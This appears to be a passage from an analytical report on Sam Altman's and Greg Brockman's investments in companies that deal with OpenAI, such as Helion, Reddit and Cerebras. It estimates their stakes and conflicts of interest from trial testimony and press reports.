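Dilution in the June round explains only about $140 million of the gap between $4.7 billion and the *Journal*'s figure of at least $4.1 billion. Helion might also have issued shares to employees or lenders, but there is no public evidence that it did. The simpler explanation is that the *Journal* gave a minimum. Stenlund's report still put Altman's stake at about a third in October, which would be worth $5.2 billion. A range of $4.1 billion to $5.2 billion therefore covers the published evidence.

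The rejected proposal, which valued Helion at $35 billion, would have increased the value of Altman's stake by about $8.7 billion on paper, compared with about $2.9 billion in the round that took place. OpenAI's part of the deal was $500 million. Altman could not have sold $10 billion of shares in a private fusion company at that price, and might never have been able to, but he could perhaps have borrowed against them. The employees who reviewed the proposal were assessing a deal that could make their chief executive several times richer.

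It is hard to say how much Altman has gained from OpenAI's agreements with Helion. Each $1 billion increase in Helion's valuation adds about $300 million to his stake. If OpenAI's interest as a customer accounted for a tenth of the $10.1 billion rise between January 2025 and June 2026, he gained roughly $300 million from it without OpenAI paying for any electricity. The true fraction could be much larger or close to zero. Demand for power was also rising during that period, and Helion announced that Polaris had used fusion fuel and reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius. Comparing Helion's valuation with those of other fusion companies would help separate these causes, as would the presentations Helion gave to investors.

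### What did Altman recuse himself from?

Altman testified in May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies made their 2024 agreement and did not sign it. He knew about the March 2026 agreement but was not familiar with its details.

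On that definition, he could ask the board to consider Helion, vouch for it and propose a $500 million investment without breaking his recusal. His account and the *Journal*'s reporting are therefore compatible. Business Today's summary also has him recused from formal decisions on Helion at the time he was pushing for the investment. But recommending a deal can influence it as much as approving it does, particularly when the person recommending it is the boss of those who will assess it. (A later section considers how well recusal works in general.)

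Much of Altman's work at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, which overlapped with Helion's business. After stepping aside from the Helion contract, he could still help decide how much electricity OpenAI would need and how far ahead it should plan. A company that expects to need 50 gigawatts in 2035 has more reason to sign with a fusion startup than a company with smaller plans. Large plans could have been sensible for OpenAI and still have helped Helion.

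The public record doesn't show how much Altman's recommendation mattered. Minutes of the late-2022 board discussion might show what he told the directors about his stake and whether they considered other suppliers. The price and conditions in the two agreements would show whether OpenAI gave up anything of value. If OpenAI got a free option on cheap electricity, the agreements may have been good for the company, regardless of how they affected Altman.

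### How good is Altman's defence?

When Altman testified, OpenAI had not bought or received any power from Helion. This is a good answer to the charge that he used the agreements to move OpenAI's money into his own company, since OpenAI could not have overpaid for power it had not bought. He may still have gained from the agreements, because Helion was already using the second one to attract investors.

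The rejected investment also counts partly in OpenAI's favour. Altman wanted the deal and stood to gain billions on paper, but OpenAI was able to refuse him, which critics of its governance might not have expected. But employees' reluctance to write down their views suggests that the review was somewhat uncomfortable. The refusal is also weak evidence about the power agreement that followed, which was much easier to approve because a right to buy electricity costs far less than $500 million in cash.

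Altman can also point out that many others believed in Helion. Microsoft signed with Helion before OpenAI did, and Nucor, another backer, has no obvious reason to please him. Helion's investors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Helion competitor, so an AI company can want fusion power even if its chief executive does not own a third of the supplier. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI would have considered Helion under a different chief executive.

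But some of these endorsements are less independent than they look. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, SoftBank and Thrive invested in both companies, and Peter Thiel, whose firm Mithril Capital backed Helion, was Altman's mentor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also has a stake in Helion. None of the other deals shows that 50 gigawatts was a reasonable amount for OpenAI to seek, and Microsoft's agreement was for a thousandth of that amount.

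Altman first invested in Helion in 2014 or 2015, when he could not have known that OpenAI would need gigawatts of electricity, and even his $375 million investment came before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that he did not pick Helion in order to sell power to OpenAI. But he still had a conflict of interest once OpenAI became a possible customer, and the early date is not evidence about why he invested more in January 2025, after the first agreement.

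## Which other companies in Altman's portfolio have dealt with OpenAI?

Helion has no revenue and its shares don't trade on an exchange, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's interest was worth to it. Reddit's shares, however, were already trading when it made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, so the effect on Altman's wealth was visible within a day.

### Reddit

Altman first invested in Reddit in 2014 and ran the company for eight days that year after its chief executive resigned. He stayed on its board until 2022, according to *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners in Reddit's IPO* (Robison, 2024). Reddit's prospectus listed him as the third-largest shareholder, with 8.7% of the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) noted that the shares belonged to entities affiliated with him. Outside investors in his funds may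 therefore have owned some of them. Fortune (2024) reported that he did not plan to sell any shares when Reddit listed in March 2024.

Two months later, OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership that gave OpenAI real-time access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT and other products. In return, Reddit got AI models for building new features, and OpenAI agreed to become one of its advertising partners. The price became public only at the Musk trial two years later, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about what GeekWire described as a $200 million data deal.

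Reddit's shares were up 13.7% at one point the morning after the news, according to Counts and Ghaffary (2024). Jin and colleagues, who put the rise at 10%, calculated that it added $69 million to Altman's stake and brought it to $754 million. He and his entities owned 7.6% of Reddit by then, so a $69 million gain implies that Reddit's total value rose by about $900 million, four and a half times what OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay.

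Altman's proportional share of $200 million in revenue would have been about $15 million, before Reddit's costs and taxes. Most of the $69 million must therefore have come from investors' new expectations for Reddit, such as similar payments from other AI companies or more advertising. Although some of the rise may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, the episode shows that a contract can be worth far more to a supplier's shareholders than the money it brings in.

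OpenAI disclosed the conflict of interest when it announced its partnership with Reddit (OpenAI, 2024). It said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the partnership, and that the independent board had approved it. A reader could easily have concluded that Altman had stayed out of the deal.

Altman testified in 2026 that a legal threat had led to mediation, which produced the deal, and that the board wanted him involved because he knew the background best, GeekWire reported. Molo called this an "obvious conflict" and accused him of leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he said, Reuters reported.

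These accounts can both be true, since Altman could have taken part in talks that someone else led. But the 2024 statement left out his part in the talks, which was the most important fact. By the time a deal reaches the board, the negotiators have largely settled the price, and directors who see only the final terms cannot tell whether a tougher negotiator would have got better ones. Having colleagues in the talks helps somewhat, though they worked for Altman.

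The legal threat makes Altman's role look worse if it came from Reddit, which seems likely because other publishers had already sued OpenAI for using their work. In that case, OpenAI was settling a dispute through a negotiator who owned part of the other side. He still had a sensible reason to be there, since he had been a Reddit director for seven years and probably understood its position better than anyone else at OpenAI. His knowledge and his shares came from the same relationship, so the board could not easily have had the knowledge without the conflict of interest, but it could have asked him to brief the negotiators and then leave.

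OpenAI would probably have wanted Reddit's posts under any chief executive. It was signing agreements with other publishers at the time, and Google signed a deal with Reddit in February 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, although its leadership included no comparable Reddit shareholder. The Google deal also provides a rough check on the price. OpenAI paid about as much per year as Google if its $200 million covered three or four years, but more than three times as much if it covered only one, which would need explaining.

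Reddit's shares kept rising after the deal and had reached $114 by October 2024, which made Altman's 12.2 million shares worth about $1.4 billion, according to *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion dollars* (Confino, 2024). The increase since May was more than nine times the $69 million one-day gain that followed the OpenAI announcement, and the most recent rise came after a strong earnings report. Altman had sold the stake by the end of 2025. It is unclear how much he received, but if he sold at close to the October 2024 price, he would have realized the $69 million gain.

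### Cerebras

Cerebras makes computer chips the size of a dinner plate that run AI models quickly. OpenAI considered buying the company in 2017. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit show Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, planning to negotiate merger terms and examine Cerebras more closely. Data Center Dynamics reported that he told Altman and Musk the purchase would probably go through Tesla, Musk's car company, if OpenAI went ahead.

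Altman made his first investment in Cerebras that same year. Reuters reports in *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged in court that he also held Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. A takeover usually pays shareholders more than their shares were worth before, so both men might have profited if OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, had bought Cerebras.

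Musk knew about the talks, because Sutskever wrote to him about them and he took part in the discussion. It is less clear whether Altman or Brockman told him that they owned shares. The conflict of interest that Sutskever raised concerned Tesla, whose duty to make money for its shareholders might clash with OpenAI's mission. The group eventually dropped the idea, and the legal filings do not give a reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017*. The emails are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's interest did not depend on Altman's investment, since Sutskever was pressing the idea and Musk was willing to discuss it.

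Eight years later, in December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which Cerebras would install between 2026 and 2028. Early reports valued the contract at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI can buy more capacity by the end of 2030, up to 2 gigawatts in total. In January 2026 it lent Cerebras $1 billion to help it expand, and Cerebras can repay the loan in computing capacity instead of cash.

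The contract was much larger than Reddit's, but Altman's stake was tiny. Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* reports that he owned 89,373 shares. That was about 0.05% of the company, far below the 5% at which a prospectus has to list a shareholder, so his holding became public through the Musk trial instead.

Some press reports valued the stake at $3.2 million and others at about $30 million because they valued the same shares on different dates. Multiplying his 89,373 shares by the prices in the prospectus and on the first day of trading gives the following values.

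| Date | Price per share | Value of Altman's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round, September–October 2025 | $36.23 | $3.2 million |
| Funding round, January–February 2026 | $89.02 | $8.0 million |
| Price in the public offering, May 2026 | $185.00 | $16.5 million |
| First trade, 14 May 2026 | $350.00 | $31.3 million |
| Close, 14 May 2026 | $311.07 | $27.8 million |

The closing price comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026). At that price, Altman's shares were worth about $25 million more than at the end of 2025. Brockman's roughly 78,000 shares were worth $14.4 million at the offering price, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and about $24 million at the close, according to Newcomer.

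Cerebras's contract with OpenAI came between the two funding rounds, and its share price in the second was almost two and a half times the price in the first. Investors were also becoming more interested in AI chips in general, so the contract doesn't explain the whole increase. But Cerebras had tried to go public before and pulled back, and a $20 billion order from the best-known AI company must have made a second attempt easier.

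Altman also helped more directly by appearing in a promotional video for the listing and praising Cerebras's chips as the best available for running models at high speed, Fahrutdinov reported, citing The Information. A satisfied customer might do the same, but Altman also owned shares in Cerebras.

OpenAI also stood to gain if the listing succeeded. Along with the contract, it received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. OpenAI received the right to the first 4.5 million when it made the loan. It gets another 5.6 million once it has paid certain fees or Cerebras's market value has averaged more than $40 billion over 30 days, and the rest as Cerebras delivers the capacity. If OpenAI buys the full 2 gigawatts, the whole warrant would be worth $10.4 billion at the first day's closing price.

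This warrant is the best evidence that OpenAI looked after its own interests. It covers 374 times as many shares as Altman owned, and issuing them dilutes every existing shareholder, including him. An executive who wanted to enrich himself through Cerebras would have had no reason to seek such a warrant for OpenAI. The warrant also means that Altman's promotion of the listing benefited his employer.

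Brockman had an even clearer incentive to get OpenAI a good price because, unlike Altman, he held direct equity in the company, worth nearly $30 billion. If a bad contract had reduced OpenAI's value by just 0.1%, he would have lost about $30 million, more than all his Cerebras shares were worth.

Other companies also had confidence in Cerebras. The investment firm Fidelity put $700 million into Cerebras's funding round in autumn 2025, before OpenAI signed its contract. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began a multi-year partnership with Cerebras in March 2026. Both companies committed far less than $20 billion, so their decisions are better evidence for OpenAI's choice of supplier than for the size of its order.

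### Purchases and investments by OpenAI

An acquisition creates a sharper conflict of interest than a supply contract. When OpenAI buys a startup, it pays the startup's shareholders directly, so an executive who owns 5% of the startup can expect about 5% of the price.

In October 2025, OpenAI bought Software Applications, which makes an AI assistant for Mac computers called Sky. OpenAI disclosed that an investment fund associated with Altman had held a passive stake in the company. It said that two other executives, Nick Turley and Fidji Simo, had led the purchase and that independent committees of the board had approved it. The disclosure was similar to the one about Reddit, but it named the people in charge, and there is no sign that Altman negotiated the purchase. Neither the price nor the size of the stake is public, so the amount of money at issue is unknown.

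Altman was much more involved with Stoke Space, a rocket company he personally approached about a takeover by OpenAI. Business Today reports that Altman's husband made the family's investment in Stoke through Hydrazine. The couple would presumably have benefited in the same way whichever of them chose it.

The Stoke talks ended without a deal. In February 2026 Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, which surprised some of the people involved in the negotiations. After the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active. It is hard to tell whether Altman had changed his mind about the technology or was playing down a plan he still liked. Without data centres in space, the case for OpenAI buying a rocket company looks weak.

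Altman co-founded the brain-computer startup Merge Labs and sits on its board but, unusually, has no money or equity in it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge and that the two companies would work together on AI. By the formula for an executive's change in wealth, Altman gains nothing if Merge succeeds. But as a director he owes loyalty to Merge, and as a founder he presumably wants it to do well. A rule that covered only shareholdings would miss this conflict.

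### Suppliers, customers and research partners

Stripe is the second-largest holding on the court's list, at $633 million, and its dealings with OpenAI are probably the most ordinary. It processes payments, including those for ChatGPT subscriptions. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers brought up Stripe alongside Cerebras and Helion, but so many internet businesses use Stripe that a contract with it is poor evidence of favouritism. Stripe was worth $65 billion in 2024, according to Quartz, so Altman's stake would be only about 1% of the company. If OpenAI paid Stripe an extra $10 million in fees, Altman's share would be about $100,000 at most.

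OpenAI gave Retro Biosciences technical help by working with it on a specialised AI model for redesigning proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells, which Retro hopes to use against ageing. The main things of value in a project like this are researchers' time and early access to a model, and both are hard to price. OpenAI also benefited, because it could test its models on real laboratory problems. However, a biology company with no link to Altman might have offered the same opportunity, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it chose Retro.

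Humane, an OpenAI customer, sold a small AI device that people pinned to their clothes and that relied partly on OpenAI's models. When a startup in Altman's portfolio buys from OpenAI, OpenAI might charge it too little or give it better access than its competitors get. This hardly matters any more for Humane, because the device sold badly and HP bought much of the company's technology in 2025.

Altman personally invested more than $1 million in Rain, another chip startup. *Wired* reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter in 2019 saying it intended to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. Rain is not on the court's list of companies that had done business with OpenAI, which suggests that the letter never led to a purchase. But the letter may still have helped Rain, because a startup can show one to investors, much as Helion later did with its own agreement.

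### How do the cases compare?

| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI | Outcome | Who negotiated or approved for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 7.6%, $754 million in May 2024 | Data deal, reportedly $200 million | Signed 2024 | Chief operating officer led and Altman took part; board approved |
| Cerebras | About 0.05%, $3.2 million at end of 2025 | Computing contract, over $20 billion | Signed 2025 | Unclear |
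| Stripe | About 1% or less, $633 million | Payment services | In use | Unclear |
| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | Joint research | Under way or complete | Unclear |
| Software Applications | Passive stake, size unknown | Purchase of the company | Completed 2025 | Two other executives led; board committees approved |
| Humane | Unknown | Use of OpenAI's models | Ended with the product | Unclear |
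| Rain | More than $1 million | Plan to buy $51 million of chips | Non-binding, apparently dropped | Unclear |
| Merge Labs | None, but a board seat | Investment by OpenAI and joint research | Announced 2026 | Unclear |
| Stoke Space | Held through family office, size unknown | Purchase or controlling stake | Proposed, then inactive | Altman made the approach |

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how much Altman stood to gain from it. If OpenAI had overpaid by 5% in its two largest deals with companies on this list, the extra cost would have been $10 million for Reddit and $1 billion for Cerebras. Altman's 7.6% share of Reddit's extra money would have been $760,000, while his share of Cerebras's would have been about $480,000.

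The concern with Reddit is mainly about Altman's motives. He held a stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars and took part in the talks, so it matters a lot who else was there and how hard they bargained. The possible harm to OpenAI was limited because it could not lose much more than the $200 million it agreed to pay.

Altman had little financial motive to favour Cerebras. A $25 million gain is less than 1% of his estimated fortune, and he made almost three times as much from Reddit in a day. But he had been an investor in Cerebras for eight years when OpenAI signed, and people can favour a company they know and believe in even when they have little money in it. Even a slight bias would be expensive on a $20 billion contract. The most useful evidence would be the terms competing chip suppliers offered.

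Reddit, Cerebras and Stripe sold OpenAI things that other large companies were also buying, so OpenAI might well have made similar deals under a different chief executive. That is harder to say of Retro, Merge Labs and Stoke Space, because life extension, brain implants and rockets are not obvious priorities for a company that sells AI models. Altman had backed or helped to found a company in each of these fields, and OpenAI may have followed his interests mainly because of his excitement about the ideas rather than the money.

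Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that an independent audit committee reviews all potential conflicts involving directors and officers, as Quartz reported. If the committee reviewed each of these deals, it should know who proposed it, what the alternatives were and how much Altman owned. Outsiders know at most one of those things for most of the companies in the table.

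## What does it mean that Altman holds no equity in OpenAI?

Altman has often responded to questions about his motives by pointing out that he has no shares in OpenAI. This removes one reason to put profit ahead of safety, but it also means that almost all of his financial interests lie outside the company.

### From the Senate to Vanity Fair

Altman made the best-known version of the claim in May 2023, while testifying to a Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. He had just proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models, along with safety tests and independent audits. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then suggested that Altman made a lot of money. "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman answered, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.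 When Kennedy told him he needed "a lawyer or an agent", Altman replied, "I'm doing this cuz I love it."

When the question came up again a month later at a Bloomberg conference, Altman said that he had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as having an impact and being in the room for interesting conversations. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) also gave a more formal reason for the arrangement. Most members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were supposed to be independent of the company, and Altman, who sat on the board, initially went without a stake to help preserve that majority. He joked that he had considered taking a single share so he would never have to answer the question again.

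By 2026 Altman regretted his decision not to take equity. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October, he called having no equity "this big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said the choice had been a mistake because most people don't think about the world that way, and that he wished he had just taken the stock.

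Altman may be right that people are suspicious of someone who turns down a fortune. The distrust probably also arose because the facts qualifying his claim came out over several years, sometimes from other people.

### What did the claim leave out?

Altman's remark about his pay was close to the truth. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today, a little less than the $76,001 that Fortune had reported. His Reddit stake gained more than 1,000 times his 2024 pay in a single day when OpenAI announced its deal with Reddit.

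Altman has a small indirect exposure to OpenAI as a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund that invested in the company, which means he has money in the fund but does not run it. He called his possible gain "immaterial" in 2023 and described the exposure as a "tiny, tiny sliver" in the Vanity Fair interview. Its exact size is not public. If his share were 0.001% of the company, it would have been worth $270,000 when OpenAI was valued at $27 billion. At the valuation of more than $850 billion cited in WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, it would be worth at least $8.5 million, ignoring dilution, or about 0.2% of the value of his Helion stake.

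Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited this exposure at the 2026 trial to suggest that Altman had misled the Senate, Tech Brew reported. Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court and conceded that he had not told the senators about it. He said people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", according to AIChief. Molo asked whether Altman had considered Kennedy "a very sophisticated investor".

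Molo's point was valid but fairly minor. When people say they have no equity in a company, they usually mean they hold no shares in it, and in that sense Altman's answer was true. A few million dollars of exposure through a fund he didn't control would hardly have changed how the senators saw him.

Altman's answer also left out his outside wealth, which was a more important omission. Kennedy had asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman spoke only about what he made from OpenAI. He was then Helion's chairman and a large investor in it, and Microsoft became its first customer the month of the hearing. No senator asked him about this, and he had no obvious duty to volunteer it in a few seconds of banter. But anyone who heard the exchange could easily have concluded that he had no financial interest in how quickly AI grew.

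He also once held an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by the venture firm Sequoia. Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss about it in an interview before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and said he had since sold it. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* contrasts this with OpenAI's website, which described the Y Combinator investment as his "only interest" in the company. Both statements could be accurate if he sold the Sequoia investment before OpenAI published its description, but the date of the sale is unclear.

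### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman also legally owned most of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI launched at the end of 2021 to back young AI companies, with $175 million from Microsoft and other investors. Regulatory filings showed that he owned more than 75% of it, Massa and Galpotthawela reported. An OpenAI spokesman, Steve Sharpe, told them that Altman had invested none of his own money in the fund and would not profit from its gains. Sharpe also said that Altman had no profit-participation units, the equity-like rights that OpenAI gave some employees.

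A person can own a venture fund without profiting from it. The general partner runs the fund and chooses its investments, while the limited partners supply most of the money and receive most of the gains. The general partner usually takes a share of the profit too, but according to OpenAI, Altman had control of the fund without that share.

Giving up that cut could have cost him a lot. The fund's gross assets later passed $325 million, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. If the whole $150 million increase was profit, a typical 20% cut would have been $30 million. It could be much less, since some of the increase may have been new money from investors.

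OpenAI said in 2024 that Altman's control of the fund was a temporary measure to get it running quickly. At the trial, Altman gave a more specific reason: he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and putting anyone else in the position would have had "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The two explanations are compatible. If the tax explanation is right, Altman controlled the fund because he had no shares in OpenAI.

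This temporary arrangement lasted more than two years. OpenAI ended it after the fund's unusual structure attracted attention, and the change became public on 1 April 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Removed as Head of OpenAI VC Fund*. Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, took over. He had led its investments in Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the language-learning app Speak, Quartz reported. OpenAI repeated that Altman had never had a personal financial interest in the fund.

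Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, according to Fortune (2024). Rude Vulture, a weaker source, describes a deposition in which a witness said that another director, Adam D'Angelo, had heard questions about the fund at a gathering of entrepreneurs and investors. According to the witness, D'Angelo asked his fellow directors about it, and in the exchange that followed they learned that Altman owned it. This fits Toner's account, but the witness may have been Toner herself, in which case it is not independent confirmation.

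There is no evidence that Altman made money from the fund. Its ownership still mattered, because whoever controls a fund decides which startups receive its money. Altman still legally owned the fund when the board dismissed him for five days in November 2023, though most people would have assumed it belonged to OpenAI. The directors had good reason to want to know about his ownership, since his lack of a financial interest was part of the case for the board's independence.

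### Has OpenAI given him shares since?

OpenAI has considered giving Altman equity. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the company was discussing giving him a stake of about 7% as part of its planned restructuring. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, said at the time that directors had talked about whether to pay Altman in equity but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision.

The restructuring finished in October 2025, apparently without granting Altman equity. Reuters reported in May 2026 that he held no direct equity, and he confirmed in the Vanity Fair interview that this was still true. OpenAI has given no public sign that it plans to grant him any, although his regret suggests he might accept it.

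A prospectus would probably settle the matter, because it has to describe what a company pays its top executives, including stock awards. But OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

### Does having no shares protect his judgement?

Altman's lack of shares probably does help when OpenAI has to choose between safety and revenue. Suppose the company's researchers want to delay a new model for more testing, which would reduce OpenAI's value by 1%. At a valuation of $850 billion, its owners would lose a total of $8.5 billion. An executive with 7% would lose $595 million, and Greg Brockman, whose stake is worth nearly $30 billion, would lose about $300 million. Altman would lose almost nothing. A delay to one model would probably not affect Helion much either, since its value depends on demand for power over many years.

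Altman's comments about a future listing illustrate the same advantage. Vanity Fair's interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price dropped. "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know," Altman said. He also said that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. A CEO who owns no shares can more easily be relaxed about a falling share price, and a board should arguably want that attitude in safety decisions. But Altman doesn't make these decisions alone, and many of the colleagues and investors who influence them own shares.

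The opposing view is that Altman, despite having no shares in OpenAI or large salary, still has financial interests in other companies. Business Today notes that boards of public companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them in equity, so that most of their potential gains and losses depend on the company they run. Altman's position is nearly the reverse. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general raised related concerns with the SEC and asked it to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before a listing.

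Each view is right about some decisions. Altman has little money at stake when OpenAI decides whether to delay a model, but he may have a great deal at stake when it chooses a power supplier. He also stands to lose if the whole industry slows down. If a long slowdown cut Helion's value by a third, for example, he would lose at least $1.4 billion on paper. So even without shares in OpenAI, he has a financial interest in the overall pace of AI, which the senators were deciding how to regulate.

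### Who pays when OpenAI overpays?

Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million, and its chief executive owns 30% of the supplier. (This is an invented case. When Altman testified, OpenAI had bought no power from Helion, in which he owns roughly that share.) The supplier's owners are $100 million richer and OpenAI's owners are $100 million poorer. If the overpayment is X, the executive's share of the supplier is s and his share of OpenAI is e, his wealth changes by:

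(s − e) × X

| Executive's share of OpenAI | Gain through the supplier | Loss through OpenAI | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 million | $0 | +$30 million |
| 7% | $30 million | $7 million | +$23 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 40% | $30 million | $40 million | −$10 million |

A 7% stake in OpenAI removes less than a quarter of an executive's incentive to have OpenAI overpay the other company. The incentive disappears only when the executive owns equal shares of both companies, and with a larger share of OpenAI, the executive would prefer that it underpay. Equal shares are not realistic for Altman, because 30% of OpenAI would be worth about $255 billion.

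The losses would fall on OpenAI's owners, including its nonprofit, a charity that holds roughly a quarter of the company. Altman told the court that this stake was worth more than $200 billion. The charity would bear about $24 million of the $100 million loss.

The calculation assumes that each extra dollar makes the supplier worth exactly one dollar more and OpenAI worth one dollar less. It also leaves out taxes and any costs or debts that might absorb some of the money before it reached the supplier's owners, so $30 million is the most the executive would gain from the payment itself. But a supplier's valuation can rise by more than the supplier receives, as Reddit's did. If each dollar of overpayment added two dollars to the supplier's value, an executive with 30% of the supplier and 7% of OpenAI would gain $53 million instead of $23 million, and even an executive with equal shares in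 both companies would gain from overpaying.

But the formula probably understates how much equity would discourage a bad deal, because it leaves out any wider damage to OpenAI. A 7% stake would be worth about $60 billion, more than ten times Altman's stake in Helion. The executive in the example gains $23 million from the overpayment, but he would lose all of that if the deal also cost OpenAI another $330 million, or about 0.04% of its value. A scandal could easily do that, and so could a power shortage if the supplier failed to deliver. An executive with no shares would lose no money in either case, although he might lose his job.

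Giving Altman $60 billion of OpenAI stock would create a strong incentive to raise the company's value. If releasing models faster raised that value by 10%, he would gain about $6 billion, more than his Helion stake is worth. The shares would make him more careful with OpenAI's money and perhaps less careful about safety. This remedy therefore seems poor if the main concern is an AI disaster, and better if it is self-dealing. Selling his outside holdings would address the supplier problem without making him richer every time OpenAI grew.

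### Motives other than money

There is reasonably good evidence that Altman didn't take the job to get rich from OpenAI. He could almost certainly have had shares worth billions of dollars. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. It is unclear which companies that equity was in. Lopatto and Field reported that he also told the court he had been tempted by a job at Microsoft after OpenAI dismissed him in 2023. He expected that job to be easier and very well paid, but said he went back to OpenAI because he cared about its mission and its people.

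In the Vanity Fair interview, Altman said that money used to motivate him a great deal, but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. This is a little hard to reconcile with reports that he borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy more startup shares. Perhaps he invests to help bring about fusion power and longer lives. That wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because investors with those motives may be even more inclined to steer business towards the companies they back.

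Power is another possible motive. In 2023, the New York Times asked Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and mentored Altman, why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer. Graham answered that Altman probably had enough money already, and also that "he likes power". When Guiducci asked Altman in 2026 whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true". He then called it the most interesting and most impactful job in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark.

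Altman also acknowledged at the trial that he had thought about running for governor of California around 2017, WIRED reported. Molo showed the court messages from the weekend after Altman's 2023 dismissal, in which Altman discussed possible new directors with Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman said that he had needed reassurance before returning and that the old board had made the appointments. He wanted some say over who would supervise him, which is understandable after a sudden firing but also made the new board less independent of him.

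A wish for influence could affect Altman's safety decisions as much as owning shares would. His job is unusually important only while OpenAI is one of the leading laboratories, so a long pause that let competitors catch up would make his position less important even if he lost no money. But if he cares about how history will remember him, he also has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, provided he recognises the danger in time.

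## What outside interests do Greg Brockman and Elon Musk hold?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, owns a large stake in the company, unlike Altman. He confirmed in court on 4 May 2026 that his shares were worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into OpenAI. He owns about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation that Newsday (2026) reported.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the stake to argue that Brockman cared more about money than about OpenAI's mission. He read from Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman had asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman answered that his pay was "certainly secondary to the mission", SiliconANGLE reported.

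### Brockman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers

Brockman also owns shares in Helion, Stripe, Cerebras and the cloud computing company CoreWeave, all of which have done business with OpenAI. His Cerebras stake is worth about $24 million, and the sizes of the other stakes are unknown.

CoreWeave's business depends most directly on the AI buildout. It rents Nvidia chips in its data centres to AI companies. In September 2025 it put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of the first contract, so it also gains if its supplier does well, as with Cerebras.

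Stripe processes OpenAI's payments, and in 2025 the two companies developed a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT. Brockman was Stripe's chief technology officer before he helped found OpenAI, so his Stripe shares probably come from that job. Helion has given OpenAI a right to buy electricity in the future.

Brockman testified that he took part in OpenAI's discussions about Cerebras and CoreWeave. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026), he believed he had told Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, about his stakes, but he offered no proof that he had told Musk. Telling one director is weak disclosure unless she passes the information on, and Zilis left the board in 2023, two years before OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave. Any disclosure to her is therefore not evidence that the directors in office in 2025 knew of Brockman's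 stake, though they may have learned of it another way.

### The share in Altman's family office

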